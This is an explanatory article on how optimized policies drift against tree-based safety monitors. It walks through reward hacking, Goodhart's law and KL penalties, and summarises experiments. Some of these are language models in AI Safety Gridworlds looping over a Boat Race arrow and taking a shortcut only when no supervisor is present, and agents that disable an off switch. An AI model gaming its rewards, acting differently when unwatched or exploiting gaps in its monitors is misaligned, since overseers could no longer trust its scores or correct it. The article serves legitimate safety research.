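At a speed of 0.76, 2.3% of readings trigger a flag, which lowers the score by 0.11 points on average, to 0.65. At 0.74, the flag rate is 0.13% and the score is 0.73. The best speed is just under 0.74, where the harm is 0.030. Noise has therefore made the robot safer, though its harm is still more than three times the average from the engineers' test.

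A more accurate sensor, with errors of 0.005, reverses part of this improvement by raising the best speed to 0.78 and the harm to 0.038. With the original sensor, raising the penalty from 5 to 50 lowers the best speed only from 0.74 to 0.73, because the flag rate already falls quickly with distance from the threshold.

If the penalty is too small, the robot does better by driving at full speed. Without noise, it earns 0.8 by staying at the threshold and 1 minus the penalty by driving at full speed. When the penalty is below 0.2, the robot therefore chooses full speed, so it gets flagged on every trip and the harm rises to 0.1. With the noisy sensor, the cut-off is about 0.245, because driving near the threshold earns slightly less.

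The figure of 0.2 is also the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is the extra reward the best policy would gain per flag if the engineers allowed a few. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a general version of this result for penalties proportional to the violation. If the penalty factor is at least as large as the multiplier, the penalized problem has the same solutions as the problem with a strict limit.

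The shape of the penalty also matters. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the violation, usually match a strict limit only as their weight goes to infinity. If the robot lost 5 × (x − 0.8)² for a speed x above 0.8, its best speed would be 0.9. With a weight of 50, its best speed would be 0.81, still slightly over the limit. Very large weights make training noisier and can make the policy too cautious. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) tested five simulated control tasks and found no penalty weight that worked well for all of them. Weights of 0.1 or less often brought more reward and more violations, and weights from 1 to 100 usually reduced both.

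### A leaf with too few examples

So far the monitor has had one split. Suppose the engineers instead train a tree on 1,000 trips, recording the speed and the brightness of the aisle for each trip. Both are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The tree approves any leaf in which fewer than 3% of the recorded trips ended in an accident. Brightness has no effect on accidents or reward.

About ten of the 1,000 trips were faster than 0.8 in an aisle brighter than 0.95. The true accident rate for such trips averages 6.7%, but there is a 50% chance that none of the ten ended in an accident. A learning algorithm that tries many splits has many chances to find a group that was accident-free by chance. If it puts these trips in their own leaf, the tree will approve full speed in the brightest aisles and still flag it everywhere else.

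The best policy is now to use only the brightest aisles and drive at full speed. Its reward rises from 0.8 to 1, and its harm rises from 0.041 to 0.1, which is twelve times the average in the engineers' test. The policy may take a while to find this behaviour. Starting from 0.8 in an ordinary aisle, driving faster alone triggers a flag and choosing a brighter aisle alone gains nothing, so the robot has to do both at once. If it tries each change independently on 5% of trips, it tries them together on one trip in 400. Once it has found the combination, its behaviour may change abruptly.

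Drift to a leaf's edge and drift to a badly judged leaf have different causes. A policy can drift to an edge even if the tree classifies every training example correctly, because the tree gives the same verdict to the safe middle of a leaf and its riskier edge. More data won't prevent this if the threshold stays where it is, but the harm can't exceed the harm at the leaf's worst point. A badly judged leaf is an error that more examples would probably correct. Until then, the low accident rate in the leaf's data is a poor guide to how much harm the policy could do there.

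The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how language models drift toward outputs that the evaluator scores inaccurately. Early in training, a higher score usually means better work, but strong optimization pushes the model toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

### When the score and the goal part ways

Both kinds of drift are examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To apply formal versions of the law to the robot, we need a single number for what the engineers want. Suppose they count one unit of harm as ten units of reward, so that the true value of a trip is

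x − 10 × harm(x) = x − x⁴

This rises to 0.47 at a speed of 0.63, then falls to 0.39 at 0.8 and to 0 at full speed. The robot's reward rises with speed over the whole range.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its example is a household robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives one point per room never reverses a ranking. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy does reverse one, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more points than cleaning the kitchen but is worth only 2.5. A leaf in a tree-based monitor similarly gives the same score to every case that reaches it, even if some are more dangerous than others.

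Another example, close to the situation with a tree, compares a step function with a smooth curve. A delivery robot that always drives at a speed of 0.8 is always approved and has a harm of 0.041. One that drives at 0.1 on nine trips out of ten and at 0.81 on the tenth is flagged on 10% of trips, but its harm is only 0.0043. The first policy therefore has the higher approval rate but is less safe.

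Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are almost unavoidable. If the available policies include some policy and every small adjustment to its action probabilities, two reward functions can avoid all reversals only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Useful exceptions exist when there are finitely many policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects the finite result by adding a condition that rules out a degenerate case. It also shows that a reversal exists if some small change to a policy raises its value under one reward function and lowers it under the other.

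These results assume finite sets of states and actions, and they show only that a reversal exists, not that training will encounter it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and that many reversals involve complicated behaviour with a low proxy reward, which training is unlikely to find.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the true reward often rises before it falls. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it hits a face, then continues along that face.

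Suppose two numbers, care and haste, describe a policy. The proxy is care + haste, and the true reward is care − 0.2 × haste. Training starts with both at zero and raises them equally until care reaches its maximum of 1, when the true reward is 0.8. After that, only haste can rise. If it reaches 3, the proxy rises from 2 to 4 and the true reward falls to 0.4. The face in this example, care = 1, is a limit on what the robot can do, whereas a monitor's threshold that works through a penalty is part of the reward.

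Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 simulated comparisons with randomly generated rewards, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. They also derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall. It prevented the fall in every test but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the true reward and the reward used in training, which measures how much they disagree. If the engineers set this limit too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

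*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a starting policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the states and actions that this policy visits, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the starting policy had. In one example, a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times under normal driving. A policy trained to raise average speed blocks the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

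Under this definition, only the drift into the badly judged leaf counts as reward hacking. The starting policy, which chooses evenly among approved speeds, has an average true value of 0.32. Drifting to the edge raises the robot's true value to 0.39, even though it causes five times the harm. In the badly judged leaf, the trained robot moves at full speed, where its true value is 0. If the engineers gave harm more weight, drift to the edge could count as reward hacking too.

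### Staying close to the starting policy

A common way to limit both drifts is to penalize the policy for departing from its starting point. Training then maximizes

average score − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each choice by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

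In the table, the robot starts out choosing each approved combination of speed and brightness equally often, and after training it never chooses a flagged one. The thin leaf is the badly judged leaf that covers fast trips in bright aisles.

| Strength β | Average speed, one threshold | Average harm, one threshold | Trips in the thin leaf, if it exists | Average harm with the thin leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
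| No limit | 0.80 | 0.041 | 100% | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.032 | 73% | 0.070 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.019 | 8% | 0.024 |
| Starting policy | 0.40 | 0.008 | 1% | 0.009 |

A β of 0.2 removes much of the extra harm but also slows the robot by almost a quarter when there is only one threshold. A β of 0.05 slows it only a little but barely protects against the thin leaf. An extra 0.2 of reward multiplies the probability of a choice by 2.7 when β is 0.2 and by 55 when β is 0.05, so a very rare choice can become common under the weaker limit.

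Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee that uses a different measure of departure, the χ² divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit. If r is the correlation between score and true value under the starting policy, then

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × [gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy. In the example with the thin leaf, r is 0.88. Suppose the robot moves to speeds between 0.72 and 0.8, which made up about 10% of its original trips. The divergence is 9.1, the score rises by 1.50 standard deviations, and the square root is 1.44, so the true value is guaranteed to rise slightly. If the robot instead spreads its trips evenly over the thin leaf, the divergence is 80. The score rises by 2.1 standard deviations, but the square root is 4.3, so there is no guarantee. The true value in fact falls.

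KL is less sensitive than χ² to rare states. Between these two cases, KL rises from 2.3 to 4.4, while χ² rises almost ninefold. The guarantee also requires the new policy to visit only states that the starting policy sometimes visits, so it can't cover a badly judged leaf that was empty at the start.

The effect of a limit also depends on what it compares. In language-model training, the KL penalty usually compares the probabilities of actions, but over many steps small changes in action can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a simulator in which a policy gives insulin to diabetes patients and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step changes each action only a little but eventually pushes glucose levels far outside the healthy range. On the true reward, the starting policy scored −72.6 thousand and a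 policy trained without any limit scored −599 thousand. With the best β for each type of limit, limiting actions gave −73.4 thousand and limiting visited states and actions gave −47.6 thousand. Engineers could identify the best β only by measuring the true reward.

KL limits are also weak when rewards can be extremely large. Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that a faulty reward function scores at a million points. Raising this chance to one in a thousand adds about 1,000 points to the average reward and less than 0.01 to KL. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL and no real improvement. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, a KL penalty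 can still allow large real gains. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a worse case, in which further optimization lowers the true value.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. A tree's verdict is bounded, because a wrong pass can save the robot at most one penalty. The policy can still drift to a thin leaf, and an advantage of only 0.2 was enough to cause this.

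### The link to strategic classification

The applicants in the previous section, who change their features to pass a classifier, face a similar choice. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the basic model as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each input. Contestant may then change an input at a known cost. Contestant's payoff is the classifier's output minus that cost, while Jury wants outputs that are correct for the original inputs.

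Contestant's best response is to leave an accepted input unchanged and to move a rejected one to the accepted point with the lowest cost, but only if that cost is less than 2, the difference between the two verdicts. The paper's opening example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, so parents who know this can buy books they never read.

The robot follows the same rule when a new monitor starts to flag it at full speed. Slowing to 0.8 lowers its reward by 0.2, so it slows down only if the penalty is above 0.2. A robot at 0.4 would speed up to 0.8 because of the task reward. Hardt and colleagues' model doesn't account for this increase, because an accepted Contestant has no reason to move.

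Strategic changes to inputs can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) tested a classifier on spam data split evenly between positive and negative examples. It was 81% accurate on unaltered inputs but only about 54% accurate once inputs could be changed strategically, barely better than guessing. Hardt and colleagues designed efficient algorithms that account for such changes under certain kinds of cost function. They also proved that, for general cost functions, even finding an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard.

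### When the monitor overrides an action

A shield creates a different incentive from a penalty. Suppose the monitor replaces any speed above 0.8 with 0.8. The robot might learn to request 0.8, keep requesting full speed, or look for a place where the monitor doesn't intervene. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the result depends on the learning algorithm.

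The four algorithms compared here differ in how they account for a supervisor's interventions. Q-learning scores an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available in the next state, whether or not the supervisor would allow that next action. Virtual Sarsa instead uses the value of the action that the agent's own policy would choose next. Both learn the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually happens, after any override, so it takes future interventions into account but ignores the current one. Evolution strategies try whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, so they can exploit any weakness in the supervision.

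In one experiment, the agent chose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Completing the task honestly earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 more in either place. Whenever the agent entered the real task, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received −3. The environment reversed the agent's choice 10% of the time.

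All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result:

- **Q-learning and virtual Sarsa** chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Their average reward works out at −2.6.
- **Empirical Sarsa** chose the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there, for an average of 0.6.
- **Evolution strategies** behaved honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, for an average of 2.7. An honest policy would have earned 1.8.

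Langlois and Everitt argue that the first result may be the most desirable despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor. But ignoring interventions had a drawback in another test, where an agent could step on a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa took the whisky because they treated the random actions as another override to ignore. They also left an off switch alone, while the other two algorithms disabled it and avoided the whisky.

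The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A shield that always blocks an action violates this assumption, so the agent may never learn what the action would have done.

A policy that ignores its shield may also be unsafe without it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier reports of policies that repeatedly attempted unsafe actions because they had no information about the filter. In the hardest setting of *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), a policy trained under a filter collided in 98.3% of episodes after the researchers removed the filter. Adding a training term for imitating the filtered behaviour eliminated collisions in that setting. The original policy failed because it had relied on the filter to correct its actions, not because it was gaming the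 filter.

### When no harmful drift follows

Drift does no harm if the reward doesn't pull the policy toward danger. Suppose the delivery robot's reward is x × (1 − x), because parcels fall off at high speed. The best speed is 0.5, where the harm is 0.006, less than the average over approved speeds. The robot has no incentive to approach the threshold or find the thin leaf. The reward must avoid pulling toward danger everywhere the policy can go, since a reward that falls near one threshold may rise near another.

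Drift is also harmless if every approved state is acceptably safe. With a threshold of 0.5 and no badly judged leaf, the robot could drive at the fastest approved speed on every trip and its harm would still be only 0.006. The engineers need to check the worst state in every leaf, because a leaf can be safe on average but contain dangerous states near its edge. If they can describe the dangerous states, they can use the proof methods described earlier to check that the tree approves none of them.

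A third safeguard is to use features that can't change without the harm changing too. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, describe how the field distinguishes gaming, such as cheating in an exam, from improving, such as studying for it. If the monitor uses only speed, the robot can clear a flag only by slowing down, which makes it safer, but if brightness can also clear a flag, the robot can choose a brighter aisle and remain just as dangerous.

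Under this third condition, the robot can still approach the threshold, but the engineers can choose how much harm the threshold permits. A speed threshold of 0.8 permits a harm of 0.041, and limiting harm to 0.01 would require a threshold of 0.56. Real features rarely determine harm so completely. For example, when the earlier robot passed the shelves at 5.1 metres, its distance reading did not show whether someone was about to step out.

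## Experiments in which an optimizer is trained against a tree model

A direct test of harmful drift would train a policy under a tree-based safety monitor and measure the harm with something other than the monitor. Several experiments do part of this, but none does both. In some, the tree provides the agent's whole reward instead of serving as a safety check. In others, the researchers measured success with the same labels that trained the tree, or with more trees.

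### Agents that satisfied a reward tree and failed the task

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, trained agents on rewards from a decision tree. A person watches pairs of runs and picks the better run in each pair. The algorithm uses these choices to estimate an overall quality for every run, then builds a tree whose leaves hold rewards instead of verdicts. Each leaf's reward is the average quality per step of the runs that passed through it, weighted by the time they spent there:

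leaf reward = Σ (steps of run i in the leaf × quality per step of run i) / Σ (steps of run i in the leaf)

Suppose a good run has a quality of 0.5 per step and a poor run has 0.1. If the good run spent eight steps in a leaf and the poor run spent two, the leaf's reward is 0.42. The formula rewards any state that good runs often pass through, whether or not the state helped them succeed.

The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks that already had standard reward functions, which they treated as the true measure of success. In one experiment, a single person gave feedback while an agent learned two of the tasks. In FoodLava, the agent has to get around a patch of lava to reach food, and in LunarLander it has to land a spacecraft. The person judged the runs by eye, without using the standard reward, so that reward is a separate check on the tree.

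The person gave feedback only during the first 100 episodes. The researchers then stopped updating the tree and kept training the agent. In both tasks, the agent quickly reached a high score on the tree, but its true reward gradually fell after the feedback stopped.

In FoodLava, the leaf with the highest reward covered the food and some of the ground around it. The agent learned to go to this leaf but sometimes stopped before reaching the food, because the tree gave the same reward everywhere inside the leaf. In LunarLander, the tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any vertical speed. The agent kept falling fast, and the result counted as a crash under the standard reward. Both agents were gaming flaws in their trees, a misplaced threshold in the first and a missing split on speed in the second.

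Bewley and Lecue then repeated both runs with the same amount of feedback, about 600 choices or an hour of a person's time, but spread it over more of the training. The true reward ended almost as high as that of an agent trained directly on the standard reward, and it did not fall later. The best leaf in FoodLava no longer extended beyond the food. The new LunarLander tree penalized falling faster than 0.55 in the simulator's units, and the agent learned to slow down before landing. These results come from one person and very few runs, so they show that this kind of gaming can happen but not how often.

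A third task, RoboCar, shows how a tree can learn a bad rule from successful behaviour. A car starts each episode facing right and has to reach a goal at a random position. Sixty-two people compared recordings of an earlier agent. Goals ahead of the car were easier to reach, so most successful recordings showed it driving straight forward. The tree learned to penalize leaving a narrow corridor, even though the car must leave it to reach many goals.

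By episode 50, the new agent had learned to avoid the penalized areas. Its visits to the goal peaked around episode 700 of 1,000 and then declined. Bewley and Lecue compared two late episodes that ranked in the top 10% by the tree's reward. The car reached the goal in one episode but drove straight ahead in the other, although the goal was behind it.

However, when the researchers generated the preferences automatically from the standard reward, agents trained on a tree performed nearly as well on all four tasks as agents trained directly on that reward.

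### A threshold in the right place

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) applies an improved version of the method to a simulated jet. The agent has three tasks: joining a second aircraft in formation (Follow), pursuing it as it turns at random (Chase), and using it as a reference for landing (Land). The tree can split on any of 30 features, such as altitude, speed and the distance between the aircraft.

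Each task has an intended reward that the agent never sees. The researchers used it to generate 1,000 preferences over 200 episodes and later to judge the trained agent. In Chase, it is

reward = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × aiming error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50)

where the aiming error is the angle between the jet's nose and the other aircraft. The agent chooses its moves by planning. It uses a learned simulation of the jet to try out sequences of ten actions, looks for the sequence with the highest reward from the tree, takes the first action and plans again.

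The best Chase tree learned the altitude threshold of 50, and the agent flew just above it, dropping below 50 in only 8 of 500 test runs. The penalty in the intended reward starts at exactly 50 and altitude doesn't matter above that, so by that measure an agent at 51 is as safe as one at 500. If the danger instead rose gradually as the jet approached the ground, like the delivery robot's accident risk near its speed limit, the same flights would be among the most dangerous that the tree permits. The experiment shows an agent operating close to a threshold, but the intended reward can't show whether doing so is dangerous.

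The way the tree chose its splits also mattered. The original method chooses splits that make the estimated quality within each leaf as uniform as possible, while the newer one chooses those that most reduce the number of preferences the tree gets wrong. In Chase, the original method placed the altitude threshold less precisely, and when its agent flew low, it often failed to catch up with the other jet.

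Bewley and colleagues compared both methods with neural networks, the usual choice for learned rewards. They measured how much intended reward an agent lost by training on the learned reward instead of the intended one, as a share of what a random policy would lose. A value of 0 means no loss, and 1 means no better than random. These are the medians over ten repeats:

| Task | Neural network | Tree, newer splits | Tree, original splits |
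|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

A negative value means the agent did better with the learned reward than with the intended one, perhaps because the learned reward guided it better along the way. The trees did worst in Follow, where the intended reward is a weighted sum, which a tree can only approximate with flat steps. The networks' advantage was smaller in Chase and Land, whose rewards contain abrupt thresholds, but three tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

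In Follow and Land, the trees with newer splits predicted the preferences more accurately than the networks did, but agents trained on those trees did worse than agents trained on the networks. So a model's accuracy on a fixed set of examples was a poor guide to how well it would work as a target for optimization. If engineers choose a safety monitor for its test accuracy, it could likewise work poorly when an agent is optimized against it.

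The best Chase tree had 17 leaves, and its rewards had a correlation of 0.903 with the intended ones on the runs recorded during training. Some leaves were still wrong:

- **Leaf 13** contained a single time step. The step came from one of the best runs, so the leaf received a high reward, although the jet was more than 73 units from its target and the ideal distance is 20.
- **Leaf 16** combined ordinary states with several very bad ones. Bewley and colleagues suggest that another split at an altitude of 50 might have separated them.

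The tree also had no distance threshold below 43.3, so it could not use distance to distinguish a jet at 20 from one at 43. The intended reward differs by 23 points per step between those two distances.

Leaf 13 is a real example of a thin leaf like the delivery robot's. It did no visible damage here, because the agent did no worse than one with direct access to the intended reward. One possible reason is that the algorithm rebuilt the tree after every episode, using new preferences that included the agent's latest run. If the agent had started to exploit a bad leaf, the next comparisons would probably have lowered that leaf's reward. In the failed FoodLava and LunarLander runs, the tree stopped changing after episode 100, so nothing could correct it.

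### Trees built from an agent's mistakes

In *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Carmel and Katz (2023) used trees in a way much closer to safety monitoring. They recorded a trained agent, labelled each state-action pair as desirable or undesirable, and fitted a decision tree to the labels. They then trained the agent again and reduced its reward whenever the tree flagged an action.

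The method penalizes a flagged action by multiplying a positive reward by α, a number between 0 and 1, or dividing a negative reward by α. In the game Snake, the agent normally loses 1 point for moving away from an apple and gains 10 for eating one. With α = 0.1, it loses 10 points for a flagged move away from the apple, as many as it gains by eating one. If an action's reward is close to zero, the method barely penalizes it, however bad the action is.

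The researchers tried several values of α on three systems. The figures below show the largest falls in the share of actions that counted as undesirable:

| System | Undesirable behaviour | Fall in its frequency | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data | Slowing down when the network is almost clear | About 60% | Same or higher |
| Traffic lights | Giving green to empty lanes while others are jammed | 89.4% | Higher |
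| Snake | Turning away from an apple with no obstacle nearby | 93% | About 1.5% lower |

These are large improvements, but the study counted the same kind of behaviour that the trees had learned to detect, rather than measuring harm independently of the trees. The paper also does not specify whether the original labelling rule or the tree classified the actions after retraining.

The choice could matter because the tree and the labelling rule do not match perfectly. For Aurora, one condition for a bad action was that the ratio of packets sent to packets received was below 1.2 in all of the last ten readings. An important branch of the tree checks whether four particular readings are below 1.195 and whether the average of three readings is below 1.2. If one of those four readings is 1.197 and the rest are lower, the labelling rule still counts slowing down as undesirable, but this branch does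 not. If the tree did the counting, a retrained agent could have shifted some of its bad actions to cases the tree misses, and the results would not have shown it. Such cases were probably rare, since the tree matched more than 99.5% of the original labels, but those labels describe the agent before retraining could reward it for finding them.

Counting with the original rule would avoid that problem but would still miss any harm the rule doesn't describe. In the traffic simulation, a lane counts as jammed only if cars are in both segments nearest the lights, so a controller that left a single car waiting indefinitely would not count as misbehaving. The longest wait at the junction would be a better test of whether the tree had achieved its purpose.

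The reward provides some separate evidence that the agents did not merely exchange one fault for another. But it also makes the experiment an easy test. Slowing down on a clear network and giving green lights to empty lanes hurt performance, so avoiding them usually earns more reward even without a penalty. The agents therefore had little reason to game the tree. A harder test would penalize a behavior that raises reward, such as speeding, and check whether the agent found a way to keep the extra reward.

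### Molecules designed to please a forest

Chemists have run the experiments closest to training an agent against a tree-based safety monitor. They train a random forest to predict whether a molecule will act on a particular protein, then have a program design molecules that the forest scores highly. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019), the program optimized the score from one forest while the researchers tracked the scores from two others.

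*Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) describes how Renz and colleagues split each data set into two random halves. They used one half to train both the forest that the program would optimize and a first control model, which differed only in its random seed. They trained a second control model on the other half. Each forest scores a molecule by the share of its trees that predict activity. All three forests predict the same property, so a truly active molecule should score well on all of them.

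The experiment covered three proteins and three kinds of design program. One mutates and recombines molecules, one repeatedly retrains a neural network on its own best designs, and one searches a numerical map of possible molecules. As optimization continued, the score from the first forest rose, while the control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the programs were exploiting quirks of that one forest.

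Langevin and colleagues questioned this because nobody had checked whether the forests agreed before optimization began. They set aside 10% of the molecules, added chemically similar variants, and scored them all with the forests. The scores already differed, and the gap between forests trained on different halves of the data grew with the score. For the protein EGFR, the first forest gave its highest-rated molecules scores between 0.5 and 0.6, while the forest trained on the other half scored them below 0.2.

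A gap of this kind can appear without any exploitation. Suppose two forests' scores follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, a molecule that scores s on the first forest will on average score

0.5 × s

on the second. The best of 1,000 random molecules scores about 3.2 on the first forest and only 1.6 on the second. The gap also widens as the first score rises, so a growing gap during optimization doesn't prove that the program has found a weakness in the forest.

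Langevin and colleagues estimated which control scores to expect at each optimized score, to see whether the original disagreement was large enough to explain the results. The designed molecules' control scores did not fall below the expected range. However, the test requires held-out molecules with scores similar to those of the designs. For EGFR, no held-out molecule scored above 0.6, so the test could not assess designs that scored higher.

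The researchers then built two cases in which the forests agreed from the start. For JAK2, one of the original proteins, they doubled the number of trees to 200 and raised the minimum number of molecules in each leaf from one to three. For another protein, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves. The large gap between the optimized and control scores did not appear in either case.

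This is good evidence that thin leaves and small data sets caused much of the original problem. The three original data sets contained only 40, 59 and 140 active molecules, and each side got half of them. But the new experiments also started the design programs from held-out molecules close to the forests' training data, whereas Renz and colleagues started from a much broader collection. Either change could have reduced the gap. The ALDH1 result is also less reassuring than it looks, because forests trained on nearly identical data probably share many mistakes.

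Renz and colleagues' finding that the optimized score was too optimistic still holds. A program that maximizes one forest's score will produce molecules that score higher on that forest than on equally good forests. Renz and colleagues' explanation, that the programs exploited the forest's quirks, is possible but unproven. Langevin and colleagues accept that such exploitation may occur, though they attribute the observed gap to the forests' original disagreement.

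The control forests also failed to detect one problem in these experiments. Even when all three forests agreed, the neural-network program designed molecules with little value as drugs, including some with repeated nitrogen-rich rings or long chains containing bonds between sulphur atoms. All three forests relied on the same description of a molecule, a list of the fragments it contains, and none had learned to predict whether the molecule was practical to make or use. Agreement among similar models is therefore weak evidence that a design serves its purpose.

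A better check would measure the molecule's real properties, but making and testing each design is expensive. Gendreau, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations*, replaced the laboratory with a neural network that assigns every molecule a "true" value. Unlike a control forest, this simulator provides the correct answer within the experiment. They trained a random forest or a simpler statistical model on a small sample of these values, optimized molecules against it, and looked up the true values of the best designs. Many of the selected molecules were false positives, even when the predictive model had done very well in ordinary tests. Some of these errors may again come from picking the highest scores, and the simulator is only as realistic as its design.

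Designs that are far from the training data are another warning sign. When Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues optimized three predicted properties without limiting this distance (*A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, 2025), the predictions improved while the designs became very different from the molecules used to train the models. The distance doesn't prove that any prediction was wrong, but the models' test results are no longer a good guide to their accuracy on such designs.

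The damage a flawed score can do also depends on how chemists use it. A recent review, *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, describes the risk as fairly contained when a score only ranks finished designs, and larger when a program optimizes the score during design. An alarm attached to a finished agent, like SMARLA, resembles the first case, and a monitor that supplies a training penalty resembles the second.

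The design programs received a numerical score for every molecule, but *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen et al., 2025) found that a learner given only accept-or-reject feedback was effective against two card-fraud detection systems.

### Language models trained on simple rules

Language models have also learned to satisfy simple fixed rules while missing their purpose. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based tasks, into text. Each task gives the agent a visible reward, and some also have a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. The rewards rely on checks that a decision tree could include, such as whether the agent has just moved onto a certain tile, although they are not decision trees themselves.

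In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track and earns points for moving onto arrow tiles in the right direction. It can instead earn points by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. In Absent Supervisor, the visible reward penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always penalizes it.

Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The training method samples four attempts from the same starting point and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Before training, the models did badly on both rewards and showed no comparable gap between them. The table compares the two largest trained models with larger models that received no training on these tasks:

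| Task | Model | Visible reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | Qwen2.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained | About 22 | About 0 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, not trained on the task | 24 | 48 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen2.5, 7 billion, trained (two of three runs) | About 25 | About 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen2.5, 14 billion, trained | About 40 | About 25 |
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini, not trained on the task | 28 | 13 |

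In Boat Race, the trained models learned to step uselessly back and forth instead of completing laps as intended. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did complete laps, but this earned 24 points of visible reward, compared with 22 for going back and forth. The reward therefore favoured laps only slightly, and the models found the shorter back-and-forth loop first. If all four attempts in a group go back and forth, the method has no lap to reinforce.

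The problem in Absent Supervisor is that the supervisor's presence changes the penalty but not the harm, as the brightness of the aisle does in the delivery robot's tree. Hidden reward improved with training in the larger models, but it stayed about 15 points below visible reward at both sizes. The 14-billion-parameter runs on these two tasks stopped before training had fully settled, so longer training might have changed their final scores.

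The researchers tried four changes to the training: giving credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts, telling the model to explore, letting it see more of its own history, and rewarding it for varying its output. None fixed the problem. Telling the model to explore delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor, but the model still settled on it. All four changes affect how the model searches but leave the visible reward the same.

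The Distributional Shift task is a useful comparison because its visible reward is also the true measure of success. The agent has to reach a goal in a layout that differs from the one it trained on, and training steadily improved the result at every model size. The rewards also match in Island Navigation, but most of the trained models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode early and avoided the penalty for each extra step. This lowered both the true and visible scores, so the models had failed to learn the task rather than gamed the reward.

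The tasks are very small, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't indicate what current systems would do. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a more realistic version that places the same safety problems in tasks such as moving a database or reviewing compliance.

Even a separate measure of harm can mislead if nobody looks at the behaviour that produced the score. In a task that tests whether an agent will accept being shut down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a nearly perfect hidden score of 41. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that could shut it down for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that it had picked up the object.

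## Making the monitor harder to game and checking whether it has been gamed

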